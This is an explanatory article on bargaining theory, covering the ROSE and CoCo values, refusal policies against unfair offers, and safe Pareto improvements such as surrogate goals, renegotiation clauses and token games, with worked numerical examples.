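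In Chicken, the choice of equilibrium determines the whole division. One driver going straight while the other swerves is an equilibrium, whichever driver it is, and so is a coin toss between those two outcomes. The first driver gets 6 by going straight, 0 by swerving, and an average of 3 from the coin toss. All three equilibria reach the largest possible total of 6, so there is no surplus left to share.

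Readers of Diffractor's post raised other objections. One said that a side could change its preferences before the talks so that it would want to carry out the harm. Another suggested using what actually happens when talks break down, but noted that nobody observes the conflicts that people avoid.

### When one side acts and the other can only pay

Diffractor then started again from a simpler case. In an invented example, an upstream town decides how to run a dam and a downstream town can only offer money.

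| How the upstream town runs the dam | Upstream gets | Downstream gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| For itself | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| For both towns | 30 | 50 | 80 |
| To do damage | 35 | −25 | 10 |

Both rules so far pick the plan that serves both towns, but they lead to different payments. The CoCo value starts from the damaging plan and gives the upstream town 70 of the 80. With an equilibrium fallback, the upstream town would run the dam for itself, and splitting the gain over that outcome equally gives it 55.

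Diffractor rejected the 55 because tiny changes can shift it a lot. If the upstream town finds another plan that gives it 40.01 and costs the downstream town 30, that plan becomes the fallback. The upstream share then jumps from 55 to 75, even though the new plan earns the town only a cent more than the old fallback. A side could get the same jump by acquiring a very slight preference for harming the other.

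In the ROSE solution, the downstream town pays the upstream town just enough to match the best payoff the upstream town could get by acting only in its own interest. That payoff is 40, so the downstream town pays 10, plus a cent to break the tie, and keeps 40. In general, the side that acts gets its own best payoff, and the side that pays gets the rest of the largest total the two could reach together.

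This is the only answer that meets five conditions: the two sides waste nothing, neither gets less than it can guarantee itself, duplicate options make no difference, the acting side never loses by having more options, and harm that a side could inflict at no loss to itself has no effect. The fourth condition is the axiom Diffractor had just dropped, now applied only to the acting side.

The proof starts with a made-up version of the dam in which the upstream town can choose 40 for each town or any plan that gives the downstream town at least 40. Both towns can guarantee themselves 40 and no total exceeds 80, so the solution must be 40 each. The second step lets the upstream town destroy any amount of its own or the other's payoff at no cost, which by the fifth condition changes nothing. The third step adds the three real plans. The plan for both towns gives the downstream town at least 40,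 so it was already available. The upstream town could imitate the other two by choosing 40 each and destroying the difference, so they count as duplicates. The last step removes the made-up choices and the power to destroy. The upstream town has lost options, so it can't get more than 40, but it can still get 40 by running the dam for itself. The downstream town gets the other 40.

### When both sides can act

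With two active sides, the one that moves first has an advantage, because it can choose its act and then pay the other the minimum needed for a helpful reply. Diffractor therefore calculates the result with each side moving first and averages the two. ROSE stands for random-order surplus extraction.

Suppose the first hot-dog seller has the initiative and goes to the beach. The second seller would earn the most for itself, 100, by going to the beach too, but the two would earn the most together, 180, if it went to the airport. The first seller therefore pays the second enough to bring it up to 100 for going to the airport, and keeps 80. The first seller would have kept only 40 if it had gone to the airport itself. The second seller can then do better by offering to leave the first with the same 80 if it goes to the airport instead. The total rises to 240, and the second keeps 160.

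If the second seller has the initiative, it goes to the beach. The first seller would then earn 50 by following it there and 40 at the airport, so the second guarantees the first 50 to go to the airport and keeps 190. The averages are 65 for the first seller and 175 for the second.

ROSE and the CoCo value give different divisions because they treat the first seller's option of crowding the beach differently. Crowding the beach instead of staying at the airport earns the first seller an extra 10 and costs the second seller 100. Under the CoCo value, the first seller receives half the sum, 55, on top of its 40. Under ROSE, it receives 10 on top of its 40 when the second seller has the initiative.

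Now give the first seller a button that destroys 60 of the second's profit wherever the two sell.

| | First seller | Second seller |
|---|---|---|
| CoCo value without the button | 95 | 145 |
| CoCo value with the button | 125 | 115 |
| ROSE value without the button | 65 | 175 |
| ROSE value with the button | 65 | 175 |

Pressing the button lowers the second seller's own best payoff by 60, so the first can buy its cooperation for 60 less. But it also lowers the total available to share by 60, so the first seller is no better off. Diffractor proved that this holds for any number of players. If everyone gets buttons that destroy the others' payoffs without reducing their own, and can press them alongside any other act, nobody's ROSE value changes, however powerful the buttons are.

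In the example with 100 units and fallbacks of 20 each, either side can refuse a division, so the side with the initiative takes 80 and leaves the other its fallback of 20. Each side averages 50. Arming cost 6, raised a side's own fallback by 10 and lowered its rival's by 10. Suppose these two effects are separate and the harm to the rival is a button of this kind. The armed side now gets 80 with the initiative and 30 without it, an average of 55. Subtracting the cost of its arms leaves 49, so a side no longer gains by arming.

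### Refusing unfair offers often enough

A rule can't help a side whose rival ignores it. *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013), by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, suggests a policy that one side can follow alone. He imagines two players who can read each other's source code and who will play four rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. They get 12 each if they always cooperate and 8 each if they never do. One player offers to cooperate in only three rounds while the other cooperates in all four, which would give them 14 and 9. The other player would gain by accepting 9 instead of 8, but a player known to accept such offers will receive nothing better.

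Yudkowsky's principle is that a player should accept less than a fair share, as that player judges it, only if the other side also gets less than its fair share. A player who thinks 12 each is fair would turn down 11 when the other gets 13, but could accept 10 when the other gets 11. This allows a deal with somebody who honestly has a different idea of fairness, without rewarding them for exaggerating what they think is fair.

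He later restated the policy as accepting an unfair offer with a probability just low enough that the rival expects less than it would from a fair one. In the example with 100 units, the fair share is 50 and a rival demands 60. If the other side accepted with probability three-quarters, the rival would expect exactly 50, which is three-quarters of 60 plus a quarter of its fallback of 20. The other side therefore accepts slightly less often, and expects about 35, compared with 20 if it always refused.

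Suppose the rival has armed before making its demand, so that the fallbacks are 30 and 10. The probability of acceptance must then fall to just under two-thirds. The rival again expects slightly less than 50, and has also spent 6 on arms. But once its fallback rises above 50, even certain refusal leaves it with more than the fair share, so the policy works only up to the participation limit.

This policy works without the stronger side's consent, but the stronger side has to believe it, because a side facing a demand for 60 would do better at that moment to take the remaining 40 than to refuse. The policy also requires an idea of what is fair, which Yudkowsky assumes, and the two sides can fight over that instead. A side that exaggerates its claim loses by it only because the other side refuses slightly more often than is needed to cancel the gain. One reader proposed giving each side exactly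 what the other thinks it deserves, and another objected that nobody would then lose anything by claiming too much. *Cooperative Oracles*, a post from 2017, formalizes the policy by giving every player a set of outcomes that it regards as fair.

The ROSE value follows from the same kind of refusal. Suppose each hot-dog seller thinks the fair result is the one where it has the initiative. The first then won't let the second have more than 160, and the second won't let the first have more than 50. They end up with 50 and 160, 30 less than the 240 they could earn together. Splitting the 30 equally gives 65 and 175, their ROSE values.

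### Threats that still pay

The theorem covers only what Diffractor calls unconditional threats, meaning harm that a side can inflict at no loss to itself and that falls on the rival whatever the rival does. It does not cover an act that benefits the side threatening it. Under ROSE, that side can demand roughly what the act is worth to it in return for giving it up, as the first seller did with its 10, and the damage to the other side doesn't raise that amount. Some readers thought this was right, because a rule that ignored a homeowner's ability to make theft dangerous by fighting back would favour the thief.

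A more serious gap involves conditional threats, in which the harm depends on the other side's reply. A weapon that goes off only if the rival refuses the owner's terms gives the rival a reason to accept them, even under ROSE. If the armed side's weapon in the example takes 10 from the rival only when the rival refuses, the armed side can demand 90 when it has the initiative. Its average share is 60, the same as under the equal split, so it again gains by arming. Many real threats have this form, including an invasion that follows a rejected ultimatum.

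ROSE limits how much a side can gain from a threat. Suppose one side has a weapon that takes 1,000 from a rival that refuses its demand. If nobody can demand more than the 100 units available, the armed side gets at most 100 when it has the initiative and its fallback of 30 when it doesn't, so its share is at most 65 on average. Under the CoCo value it could demand several times the whole amount. If both sides have such weapons, ROSE amounts to tossing a coin for who takes everything. A comment on the proposal describes another candidate rule that provably avoids this weakness but still needs a lot of work.

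There can also be more than one solution when the sides can't pay each other in money. The calculation then needs an exchange rate between their payoffs, and that rate depends on the outcome they choose. An outcome is a ROSE point if the calculation, run at that outcome's exchange rate, gives the same outcome. Diffractor gives an example with three ROSE points. Every ROSE point is at least as good for both sides as a coin toss in which the winner gets its favourite outcome among those the loser would still accept. Nash's rule doesn't guarantee that. Diffractor suggested choosing among the points through further rounds of bargaining, each of which narrows the range. A reader asked what would stop a stubborn side from making threats in those rounds, and Diffractor has no proof that the process works.

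Groups of three or more cause a different problem, because the first rule Diffractor tried for them can break the participation limit. That rule was a version of the Shapley value, which imagines a group forming in random order and gives each member the average of what they add. This version calculated what a group could earn by treating it as one player facing everybody else. In Diffractor's test case, a shared house contains a bomb that counts as a player. The bomb gets 0 if it explodes and −1 if it doesn't, unless somebody pays it a dollar. Any group that includes the bomb has to pay it, so almost no group gains from including it. Its share comes out just above −1, which is less than the 0 it would get by exploding.

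The final version instead ranks all the players by initiative and averages the results over every possible ranking. Every player gets at least what they can guarantee themselves, and destructive buttons still have no effect. But the number of rankings grows from 6 with three players to more than 3.6 million with ten, and Diffractor left open whether the values can be computed efficiently.

Other researchers have extended the approach that counts threats. Kohlberg and Neyman's *Cooperative strategic games* (2021) gives a simple formula for a value with any number of players who can threaten one another. For two players, it agrees with Kalai and Kalai's CoCo value. According to *Cooperative networks and Hodge-Shapley value* (2022), one of the axioms of Kohlberg and Neyman's value is "balanced threats". *Learning Strategic Value and Cooperation in Multi-Player Stochastic Games through Side Payments*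 (2023) extends the CoCo value to games in which the players' choices change the situation they face next. In these games, a player can gain bargaining power by steering the game towards better situations, even if no smaller group could threaten anybody.

### The baker and the broken sprinkler

A rule that ignores what one side could do to hurt the other may also ignore what that side could withhold. One of Diffractor's readers gave the example of a baker who has already made a loaf and can either hand it to a customer or throw it away. Neither choice benefits the baker, so under ROSE the customer pays one cent. The reader asked how an honest baker could make a living under this rule.

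The same reader suggested solving this by agreeing on the price in advance. If the ingredients cost $1, the baker can refuse to bake for less, and the customer commits to paying $1.01. If there is only an even chance that the customer will want the bread, they can agree that she pays $2.02 only if she does. The baker then recovers the cost on average, but the customer still keeps nearly all the gain. This works only if the two can make a binding agreement before baking, so it doesn't protect someone who builds something useful before knowing who will want it.

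The result also depends on how one describes the trade. If a sale takes place only when both accept a price, and the seller values a widget at $5 and the buyer at $13, ROSE sets the price halfway, at $9. The baker gets a cent because the description gives him no power to insist on a price. He would get half the value of the loaf if he could commit to throwing it away unless the customer paid. That commitment works exactly like the weapon that goes off only on refusal. ROSE cannot separate threat capacity from productive capacity when the owner gains nothing from either use. In the lawn example, both neighbours get 3 under ROSE while both sprinklers work. When one breaks, the neighbour who can still water gets 1 and the other gets 5. So a neighbour could gain 2 by breaking his own working sprinkler, as Kalai and Kalai feared.

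## Safe Pareto improvements: the same demands with less damage

Two sides can divide a gain by a rule such as the ROSE value only if both accept the rule. If they don't, their demands may add up to more than there is to divide, and each may carry out the threat behind its demand. A safe Pareto improvement keeps the demands the same but makes such a clash less harmful. A Pareto improvement is a change that benefits somebody and harms nobody. It is safe when the parties do not have to predict how the bargaining would have gone.

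### A dispute over a desert

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) begins with two imaginary countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia. Both want to annex the desert between them, where geologists have found oil. Each parliament hands the decision to a commission, led by Alice in Aliceland and Bob in Bobbesia. A commission can raise an army or send only the country's leader, and in either case it can demand the desert or refrain.

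| Payoffs to Aliceland and Bobbesia | Bob: army, demands | Bob: army, refrains | Bob: no army, demands | Bob: no army, refrains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice: army, demands | −3 and −3 | 2 and 0 | 5 and −5 | 5 and −5 |
| Alice: army, refrains | 0 and 2 | 1 and 1 | 5 and −5 | 5 and −5 |
| Alice: no army, demands | −5 and 5 | −5 and 5 | 1 and 1 | 2 and 0 |
| Alice: no army, refrains | −5 and 5 | −5 and 5 | 0 and 2 | 1 and 1 |

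If both send armies to demand the desert, they fight a devastating war. If only one has an army, it invades the other. Each country is therefore better off raising an army whatever the other does, so both commissions will raise one. They still have to decide whether to demand the desert. Alice wants to demand it if Bob will refrain and to refrain if Bob will demand it, and Bob is in the same position, so the payoffs don't determine who gives way.

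Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the parliaments cannot or will not put probabilities on what the commissions will do. The parliaments delegated the decision because they trust the commissions' judgement more than their own. Without probabilities, an ordinary compromise is difficult. If both parliaments knew their average payoffs, they could look for a fixed outcome that was better for both. As it is, Aliceland's parliament may turn down a payoff of 1 each because it believes that Alice would have won the desert.

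In general, the principals (here the parliaments) can tell their representatives to play a changed game, with fewer options and different payoffs. The changed game is a safe Pareto improvement if its outcome is certain to be at least as good for every principal as the outcome the representatives would have reached in the original game. The principals judge both outcomes by their original values.

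### Changing the instructions

In the desert dispute, each parliament tells its commission to choose only between the two options without an army. It also rewards the commission as if a clash between the two leaders were a war, so if both leaders demand the desert, the commission gets −3 while the parliament itself gets 1.

Oesterheld and Conitzer need two assumptions to predict what the commissions will do. The first is that representatives never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that removing such an option does not change how they play. The second is that representatives play two games alike if the games have the same structure once those options are removed. Two games have the same structure if their payoffs match after relabeling the options and rescaling each player's payoffs.

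By the first assumption, the commissions play the original game as if it had only the four outcomes in which both sides have armies. The changed game has the same numbers as those four outcomes. By the second assumption, Alice therefore sends her leader to demand the desert exactly when she would have sent an army to demand it, and Bob does the same.

| What the commissions would have done with armies | Payoffs to the countries | Payoffs when they do the same without armies |
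|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3 and −3 | 1 and 1 |
| Only Alice demands | 2 and 0 | 2 and 0 |
| Only Bob demands | 0 and 2 | 0 and 2 |
| Both refrain | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |

Each country gains 4 where there would have been a war, and nothing changes otherwise. The average benefit therefore depends on how likely war was. In the game's one symmetric equilibrium, each commission demands the desert with probability one quarter, so war happens one time in 16. The change would then raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. But the parliaments don't need to know any of this to see that they won't lose by the change.

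A simple ban on armies would not be safe. If the commissions kept their countries' true payoffs, demanding without an army would be better than refraining, whatever the other side did. Both leaders would demand, and each country would get 1. A country whose commission would otherwise have won the desert would get 1 instead of 2. The commissions therefore have to fear a clash between leaders as much as a war, because fear of war is what would have made one of them give way.

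Each parliament must also make its instruction depend on the other's, or Aliceland could tell Alice to raise an army after all and invade. Each parliament therefore tells the commission to play the changed game if the other side's instruction is the same, and otherwise to demand the desert with an army. A country that departed from the scheme would face an army and get at most 0. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that principals can sustain any safe Pareto improvement as an equilibrium in this way, as long as the original game gives each of them at least the payoff a hostile opponent could hold it to. They suggest that the instructions could be contracts that refer to one another, or programs on a public blockchain.

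Game theorists commonly make the first assumption, but it can fail if the representatives can bind themselves further or will meet repeatedly. The second is easier to doubt. Schelling pointed out that people often choose among several possible agreements by labels or context that the payoffs leave out. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that such context is information beyond the options and payoffs that define a game. Where it matters, the assumption either does not apply or requires somebody to carry the context over to the new game along with the options. They show that the two assumptions are compatible by imagining representatives who own a book with one page for each structure of game. A representative who drops the inferior options and then follows the matching page satisfies both assumptions. A software agent might behave much like this. A human commission that knows no soldiers will die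 might be more willing to demand the desert, whatever its contract pays.

### When only one side can change its instructions

Some improvements need only one side to commit. In the 2022 journal version, Oesterheld and Conitzer give an example with two robots that share a resource and can each work on either of two projects. The first robot can steal from the resource and by default does, so the second uses its control over access to impose tight restrictions, which slow both down. If the first robot's owner commits it not to steal, the second has no reason to control access.

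| Payoffs to the first and second owner | Stealing and tight control | No stealing and free access |
|---|---|---|
| Both robots on project 1 | 4 and 2 | 5 and 3 |
| First on project 1, second on project 2 | 1 and 1 | 3 and 2 |
| First on project 2, second on project 1 | 1 and 1 | 2 and 2 |
| Both robots on project 2 | 2 and 4 | 3 and 5 |

Every outcome is better for both owners than its counterpart. But the first owner gains 2 in the second row and 1 in the others, which could make its robot insist harder on project 1, so the second owner might fear ending up with a worse project. The first owner therefore also tells its robot to value the outcomes at the old figures of 4, 1, 1 and 2. The second owner gains exactly 1 in every row, so the two games now have the same structure.

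If only the first owner can commit, it could announce that its robot will work on project 1 without stealing, and collect 5. Oesterheld and Conitzer respond that the other side may retaliate against a commitment that leaves it with an unfair share. In experiments where one person proposes a division and the other must accept it or leave both with nothing, people often settle on an equal split, although in theory the second person should accept almost anything.

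### Surrogate goals

The commissions' fear of a clash between leaders works like a surrogate goal, which a party adds to its existing goals so that others will aim threats at it instead of at what the party really values. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed the idea in 2016 in unpublished work at the centre, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems. Tobias Baumann introduced the term in a blog post the following year.

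Baumann's post *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* gives the example of Alice, who wants money but cares even more about staying alive. Bob may threaten to kill her unless she pays him. She therefore changes her values so that she cares intensely about preventing anyone from making a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Bob now threatens to make the sphere. Alice responds as she would have to the death threat, and often pays. But if she refuses and Bob carries out his threat, he makes the sphere and she is still alive.

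The change protects Alice's life but not her money. Bob can extort as much as before, so he has just as much reason to acquire the means to threaten her.

Bob chooses what to threaten, so threatening to make the sphere must be at least as good for him as threatening Alice's life. If the sphere were too expensive to make, or Alice cared about it less than about her life, he would go on threatening to kill her. Baumann adds that if the change in what Alice cares about made threats less profitable, Bob would have a reason to punish her for it, to discourage others from doing the same. He would direct the punishment at her life, since she does not yet care about spheres when she is deciding whether to change. A change that helped Bob would also be bad for Alice. Death threats are illegal and threats to make spheres are not, so he might threaten her more often and take more of her money. Baumann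 concludes that the change should leave threats as attractive to Bob as they were before, which he calls being threatener-neutral.

This balance is hard to maintain. Better mining might make platinum cheap, for example, so Baumann suggests a surrogate that becomes easier or harder to threaten as the original goal does. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) models a further difficulty, that the threatener knows better than the target how hard each threat would be to carry out. Suppose half of the people who might threaten Alice would find making the sphere easier than committing murder, and the other half would find it harder. If she fears the sphere and murder equally, the second half will still threaten her life. If she fears the sphere enough that they switch to it too, she will give in more readily to the first half, who then do better than before.

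The surrogate must also be easy to separate from everything else Alice cares about. A sphere of an odd size almost never occurs by accident, so caring about it does not distort the rest of her life. "Preventing murder" would be a poor surrogate because a death threat would target both goals. Baumann also prefers a fear that grows with the size of the sphere, so that Bob would raise the stakes with a bigger sphere instead of adding a death threat. If Alice's relatives also want her to live but choose unrelated surrogates, Bob may return to threatening her life because that would put pressure on the whole family.

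Bob also has to believe that Alice has changed. If he thinks she is pretending, he will threaten her life, and she is no worse off than if she had done nothing. People can rarely change their values deliberately. Baumann thought the idea was more realistic for advanced AI systems, whose designers could include a surrogate goal from the start and whose opponents might be able to verify it.

### Renegotiation and simulated conflict

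Parties can also keep their values and change what they do after talks fail. Under a renegotiation clause, they make the demands they would have made anyway. If the demands are incompatible, they replace the destructive outcome with one that is better for both. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, DiGiovanni describes one form of this, simulated conflict, in which the parties honour the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one.

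Suppose one side demands 50% of a prize and the other demands 80%, backed by a doomsday device that would destroy all of it. The demands add up to 130%, so the talks fail. By default, the second side sets off the device and both get nothing. With a renegotiation clause, they make the same demands but fall back to a contest without the device. If each side has an even chance of winning and the fighting destroys a fifth of the prize, each expects 40%. The loser gets nothing, as it would have if the device had gone off. If they simulate the contest instead, the whole prize survives and each expects 50%.

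The clause has no effect when the demands are compatible. If the device would have frightened the first side into asking for only 20%, the second side still gets its 80%. The second side therefore keeps the bargaining advantage it built the device to get, provided both sides go on bargaining as if a failure would be as destructive as before. The definition leaves open whether both sides have an incentive to bargain this way, or to sign such a clause at all. The clause also has to bind the loser of the contest, who may still have the device.

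According to DiGiovanni, the scheme in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) leaves no party worse off than if it had given in completely to the other's demand. In the example, giving in would leave the first side with 20% and the second with 50%. The second side expects only 40% from the real contest. A simulated contest with even odds gives both sides at least their 20% and 50% on average. An agreement to guarantee those shares and divide the remaining 30% would also do so.

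### Promises that others can check

Surrogate goals and changed instructions work only if the other side can see what a representative is trying to achieve. That is difficult when politicians or managers make the decision in their heads. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, instead study promises whose breach others can detect from the players' actions. Reputation or a court could enforce such promises, and the players do not need representatives.

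The simplest safe Pareto improvement is a promise not to use certain options, which Sauerberg and Oesterheld call disarmament. In their example, Alice and Bob are negotiating a contract, and each can make a high, medium or low demand. Alice is a lawyer and can hide loopholes in the fine print, which benefits her whatever Bob does. Bob can protect himself by insisting on a simple contract, but simple contracts are worth less to both of them. By default, Alice uses loopholes and Bob insists on a simple contract, and if both make medium demands, each gets a payoff of 4.

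If Alice can credibly promise not to use loopholes, Bob prefers a complicated contract. They now get 5 each instead of 4 when both make medium demands, and 7 and 3 instead of 6 and 2 when Alice makes a high demand and Bob a low one. Each of the nine combinations of demands is worth exactly 1 more to each of them, so the promise is safe and does not alter their bargaining positions.

Giving up a weapon rarely leaves the rest of a game so intact. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that, under the two assumptions, a change is a safe Pareto improvement in only two cases. Either the remaining game has the same structure as the old one and each outcome is at least as good as its counterpart, or every outcome still possible is at least as good for everyone as every outcome possible before. The ban on armies in the desert fits neither case.

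In a token game, the players choose actions that have no effect in themselves, for example by writing them on paper and turning the papers over together. They agree in advance which real actions each result will lead to. Sauerberg and Oesterheld's example is a dispute between two countries over a seaway opened by melting ice. Each country can claim the disputed part by announcement or by sending its navy. If one sends its navy and the other only makes an announcement, the first wins control. Either country could also claim the whole seaway, including the part inside the other's territory, but by default neither would, because doing so alone would provoke international outrage.

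| What the two countries choose | Payoffs by default | Payoffs in the token game |
|---|---|---|
| Both announce | 2 and 2 | 3.2 and 3.2 |
| First sends its navy, second announces | 5 and 0 | 5 and 2 |
| First announces, second sends its navy | 0 and 5 | 2 and 5 |
| Both send navies | −10 and −10 | −4 and −4 |

Each payoff in the token game is 0.6 times the old one plus 2, so the two games have the same structure and every outcome is at least as good as before. The countries produce these payoffs by using lotteries to choose their real actions. If both claim the whole seaway, one with its navy and the other by announcement, the first gets 8 and the second gets −1. Giving the first country the navy role with probability two-thirds, and the other country that role otherwise, produces average payoffs of 5 and 2. When both choose the navy token, they toss a coin to decide whether to announce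 jointly or fight a real war over the disputed part, and each gets −4 on average.

The countries must therefore still fight half the time when their demands clash. In the desert example, the parliaments could make a harmless quarrel frightening by changing how they rewarded their commissions. Here the players value each result by what they actually get from it, so clashes must still do damage, or all the players would choose the navy token.

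Sauerberg and Oesterheld also prove that a two-player game has no improvement of this kind if two or more of its default outcomes with different payoffs are efficient, meaning that no other outcome or lottery would be better for one player without being worse for the other. An improvement can't change the payoffs at an efficient outcome, and each player's new payoff must be a fixed multiple of the old one plus a constant, so if two outcomes keep their payoffs, all the others must too. The desert game has three such outcomes, worth 2 and 0, 1 and 1, and 0 and 2, so a token game can't help there. A token game also can't help two sides who are dividing a fixed sum of money and might settle on more than one complete division. The seaway countries can use one only because claiming the whole seaway produces a larger total than any outcome they would otherwise reach.

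Much more is possible if the players can prove what they would have done by default. They can then agree to replace each default outcome with another, without having to keep the prospect of a clash frightening. A safe Pareto improvement exists whenever the default might lead to an outcome that could be made better for one player without making it worse for the other. Renegotiation works in much the same way. The proof is hard to obtain. Sauerberg and Oesterheld give the example of a player who everyone knows will follow the advice in a forthcoming paper.

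### Choosing between games without predicting the result

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, extend the approach to anyone who decides which game other people will play. The choice between a game of Chicken and giving both players $5 depends on how they would play Chicken, but some games can be compared without knowing that. Suppose one version of Chicken has an extra option that is always worse than another option, a second version lacks it, and a third doubles the second's payoffs and adds 4. By the same two assumptions, players who would crash in the first version would also crash in the second and do the equivalent in the third. In the paper's example, both players are sure to do better in the third version than in the first, however they would play.

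They make two more assumptions of this type. They assume that players will reach an equilibrium, though they doubt this when a game has several. They also make an assumption about games with two equilibria, one of which is better for both players. If the payoffs change only to make each player's part in the better equilibrium more attractive, players who would have chosen it before will still choose it.

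The computational results show how far a designer could automate the search for safe improvements. In the table, "hard" means that no known method is fast for every large game, and most computer scientists think none exists.

| Question | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Can principals improve a game by changing their representatives' options and payoffs? | Hard, even with two players |
| Can they do so if the representatives play with tokens that stand for any lottery over real outcomes? | Fast, if the principals know which outcomes are possible |
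| Is a particular promise to give up options an improvement? | As hard as telling whether two networks are identical apart from their labels, which is probably easier than the problems marked hard |
| Does any such promise improve the game? | Hard |
| Is there an improving token game that uses lotteries, with the players' own values? | Fast |
| Does one game on a list improve on another, under arbitrary assumptions about how play in them is related? | Hard |
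| Does it do so under any of the four assumptions above? | Fast |

The first and last results both cover the assumptions about inferior options and matching structures, but they are compatible because they involve different searches. Principals who can set any payoffs have an enormous number of possible games to search. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that when the search is limited to a list of specific games, linking the assumptions one step at a time finds every improvement that follows from them. A designer comparing a few drafts of an agreement could therefore determine which are safe, although the answer would be only as reliable as the assumption that the parties would bargain alike under each draft.

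## Who would agree to a safe Pareto improvement, and whether it invites higher demands

A safe Pareto improvement leaves each side's demand as it was, so the army or weapon that made the demand credible still earns its owner a share. The stronger side should therefore agree to it more readily than to a fixed baseline or a rule that ignores threats. But the reward for arming can grow if carrying out a threat leads to smaller losses than before.

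### The reward for arming when clashes cost less

In an invented example, two sides have 100 units to divide, and they split them equally if neither arms. One side can spend 6 on a weapon and demand 75. Its rival gives in two times out of three and keeps 25. Otherwise the armed side uses the weapon, which destroys everything. The armed side therefore gets 50 on average, or 44 after subtracting the 6 it spent, which is less than the 50 it would get by staying unarmed.

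Now suppose the two sides can settle a clash in a less destructive way that saves 42 of the 100 units. The table shows what each side gets on average.

| | Side that can arm, after any cost of the weapon | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| It does not arm | 50 | 50 |
| It arms, and a clash destroys everything | 44 | 17 |
| It arms, and the two share the 42 saved in a clash | 51 | 24 |
| It arms, and the rival keeps all 42 | 44 | 31 |
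| It arms, they share the 42, and the rival gives in only half the time | 42 | 23 |

If the side was going to arm anyway, sharing the saving gives each side 7 more. But here it arms only because of the saving, and its rival gets 24 instead of 50. The improvement is safe as long as weapons and demands stay the same, but it can hurt one side by changing what the other builds.

A surrogate goal gives the whole saving to the target, so arming is no more attractive than before. But the rival in the example now gets 42 by refusing and 25 by giving in, so it will keep giving in only if it has really come to care about the surrogate. A rival that only notices that clashes are less damaging will refuse more often. In the last row, this makes arming less attractive than it would be without the improvement.

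The armed side gains nothing from a surrogate goal, and it runs the risk that the target is only pretending to care. The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 research agenda therefore allows for a small discount. The target responds to a surrogate threat as it would to an equally credible real threat that costs slightly more to carry out. Baumann's model of threats implies a price for this discount. Suppose a threat would cost the target T and the threatener C, and α is a number between 0 and 1 for how credible the threat is. If the disagreement point is a loss of αT for the target and αC for the threatener, Nash's rule sets the payment at

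R = α(T − C)/2.

For a fully credible threat, reducing the threatener's cost by one unit raises the target's payment by half a unit. A discount of a few per cent would therefore raise the reward for threatening only slightly.

### Three reasons to stay out

Each side may prefer not to take part in an improvement even if everyone would be better off once all had adopted it. The Center on Long-Term Risk identifies three risks. The other side might take part and demand more, because it has less to fear from a clash. It might demand more without taking part. Or both sides might want an improvement but insist on different ones.

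A side can guard against higher demands from another participant by agreeing only if that participant's demand stays what it would have been otherwise. This doesn't help against a rival that stays out, because there is no agreement to withdraw. Whether the side is willing to take part then depends on how it expects that rival to behave.

Oesterheld and Conitzer call the disagreement over which improvement to use the selection problem. Suppose a war would destroy half of a prize worth 100, and the stronger side would win 70% of the time. On average, the stronger side would get 35 from a real war and the weaker side 15. They would get 70 and 30 from a simulated war, or 50 each from a coin toss. Both sides prefer either method to war, but the stronger side wants the simulation and the weaker side wants the coin toss. If neither yields, they fight the real war. The two sides are then competing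 over how to avoid the damage instead of over the prize itself, and they can compete over the choice of a baseline in the same way.

The sides may also be unable to settle on a particular compromise because they disagree about what would happen without any agreement. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) try to widen the range of disputes in which token games overcome this obstacle. They let players destroy some of their own payoff, pay each other, or make insurance-like contracts with an outsider that depend on the token game's result. In their experiments, these methods did substantially better than earlier ones.

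The desert dispute suggests how insurance could help. War leaves each country with −3, and it happens one time in 16 if the commissions play the symmetric equilibrium. Suppose that whenever both would have gone to war, they send only their leaders, which is worth 1 to each, and each pays an insurer 4. Each still ends up with −3, so a clash deters them as much as before. The insurer collects 8 one time in 16, an average of 0.5, so it could pay each country up to 0.25 whatever happens. Every outcome then improves by the same amount, and neither country has a new reason to demand more. However, the insurer would lose money if the countries secretly agreed never to clash.

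### A guarantee that needs no agreement on the improvement

DiGiovanni and colleagues asked when each side, acting on its own beliefs, would choose to renegotiate. In their model, each side submits a computer program that reads the other program's source code and then chooses an action. Each side picks the program that does best on average given its beliefs about what the other will submit, and those beliefs may be wrong.

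Their example has two people who leave the timing of a meeting to AI assistants.

| Slot the assistants agree on | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Slot 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Slot 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Slot 3 | 1 | 1 |
| None | 0 | 0 |

Each person may expect the other's program to give way to one that always insists. Both then submit programs that always insist, and the meeting never happens.

A renegotiation program keeps whatever program its owner would have used as a default. It departs from the default only if the two defaults would produce a wasteful outcome and both sides' programs would replace that outcome with the same better one. Adding this procedure can't hurt a side as long as the other side responds to the new program as it would have responded to the default, because the outcome changes only when both sides gain. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that a side will prefer to renegotiate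 if doing so can't hurt it, and from this they show that both sides will.

Both programs must still name the same replacement, so the selection problem remains. To get around this, each program announces a set of outcomes it would accept. If the sets overlap, a rule known to both picks an outcome from the overlap, chosen so that no other outcome there is better for both. The sides have no reason to fight over this rule, because a side that dislikes it can change its set to compensate. Each set may also depend on the other program, so a side can accept a modest outcome with a stubborn opponent without giving up a better deal with a more generous one.

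Under the theorem's assumptions about beliefs, both sides will include enough outcomes in their sets to guarantee each side at least its payoff in the efficient outcome that is worst for it. For the meeting, that payoff is 1 for each assistant, so they always agree on a slot.

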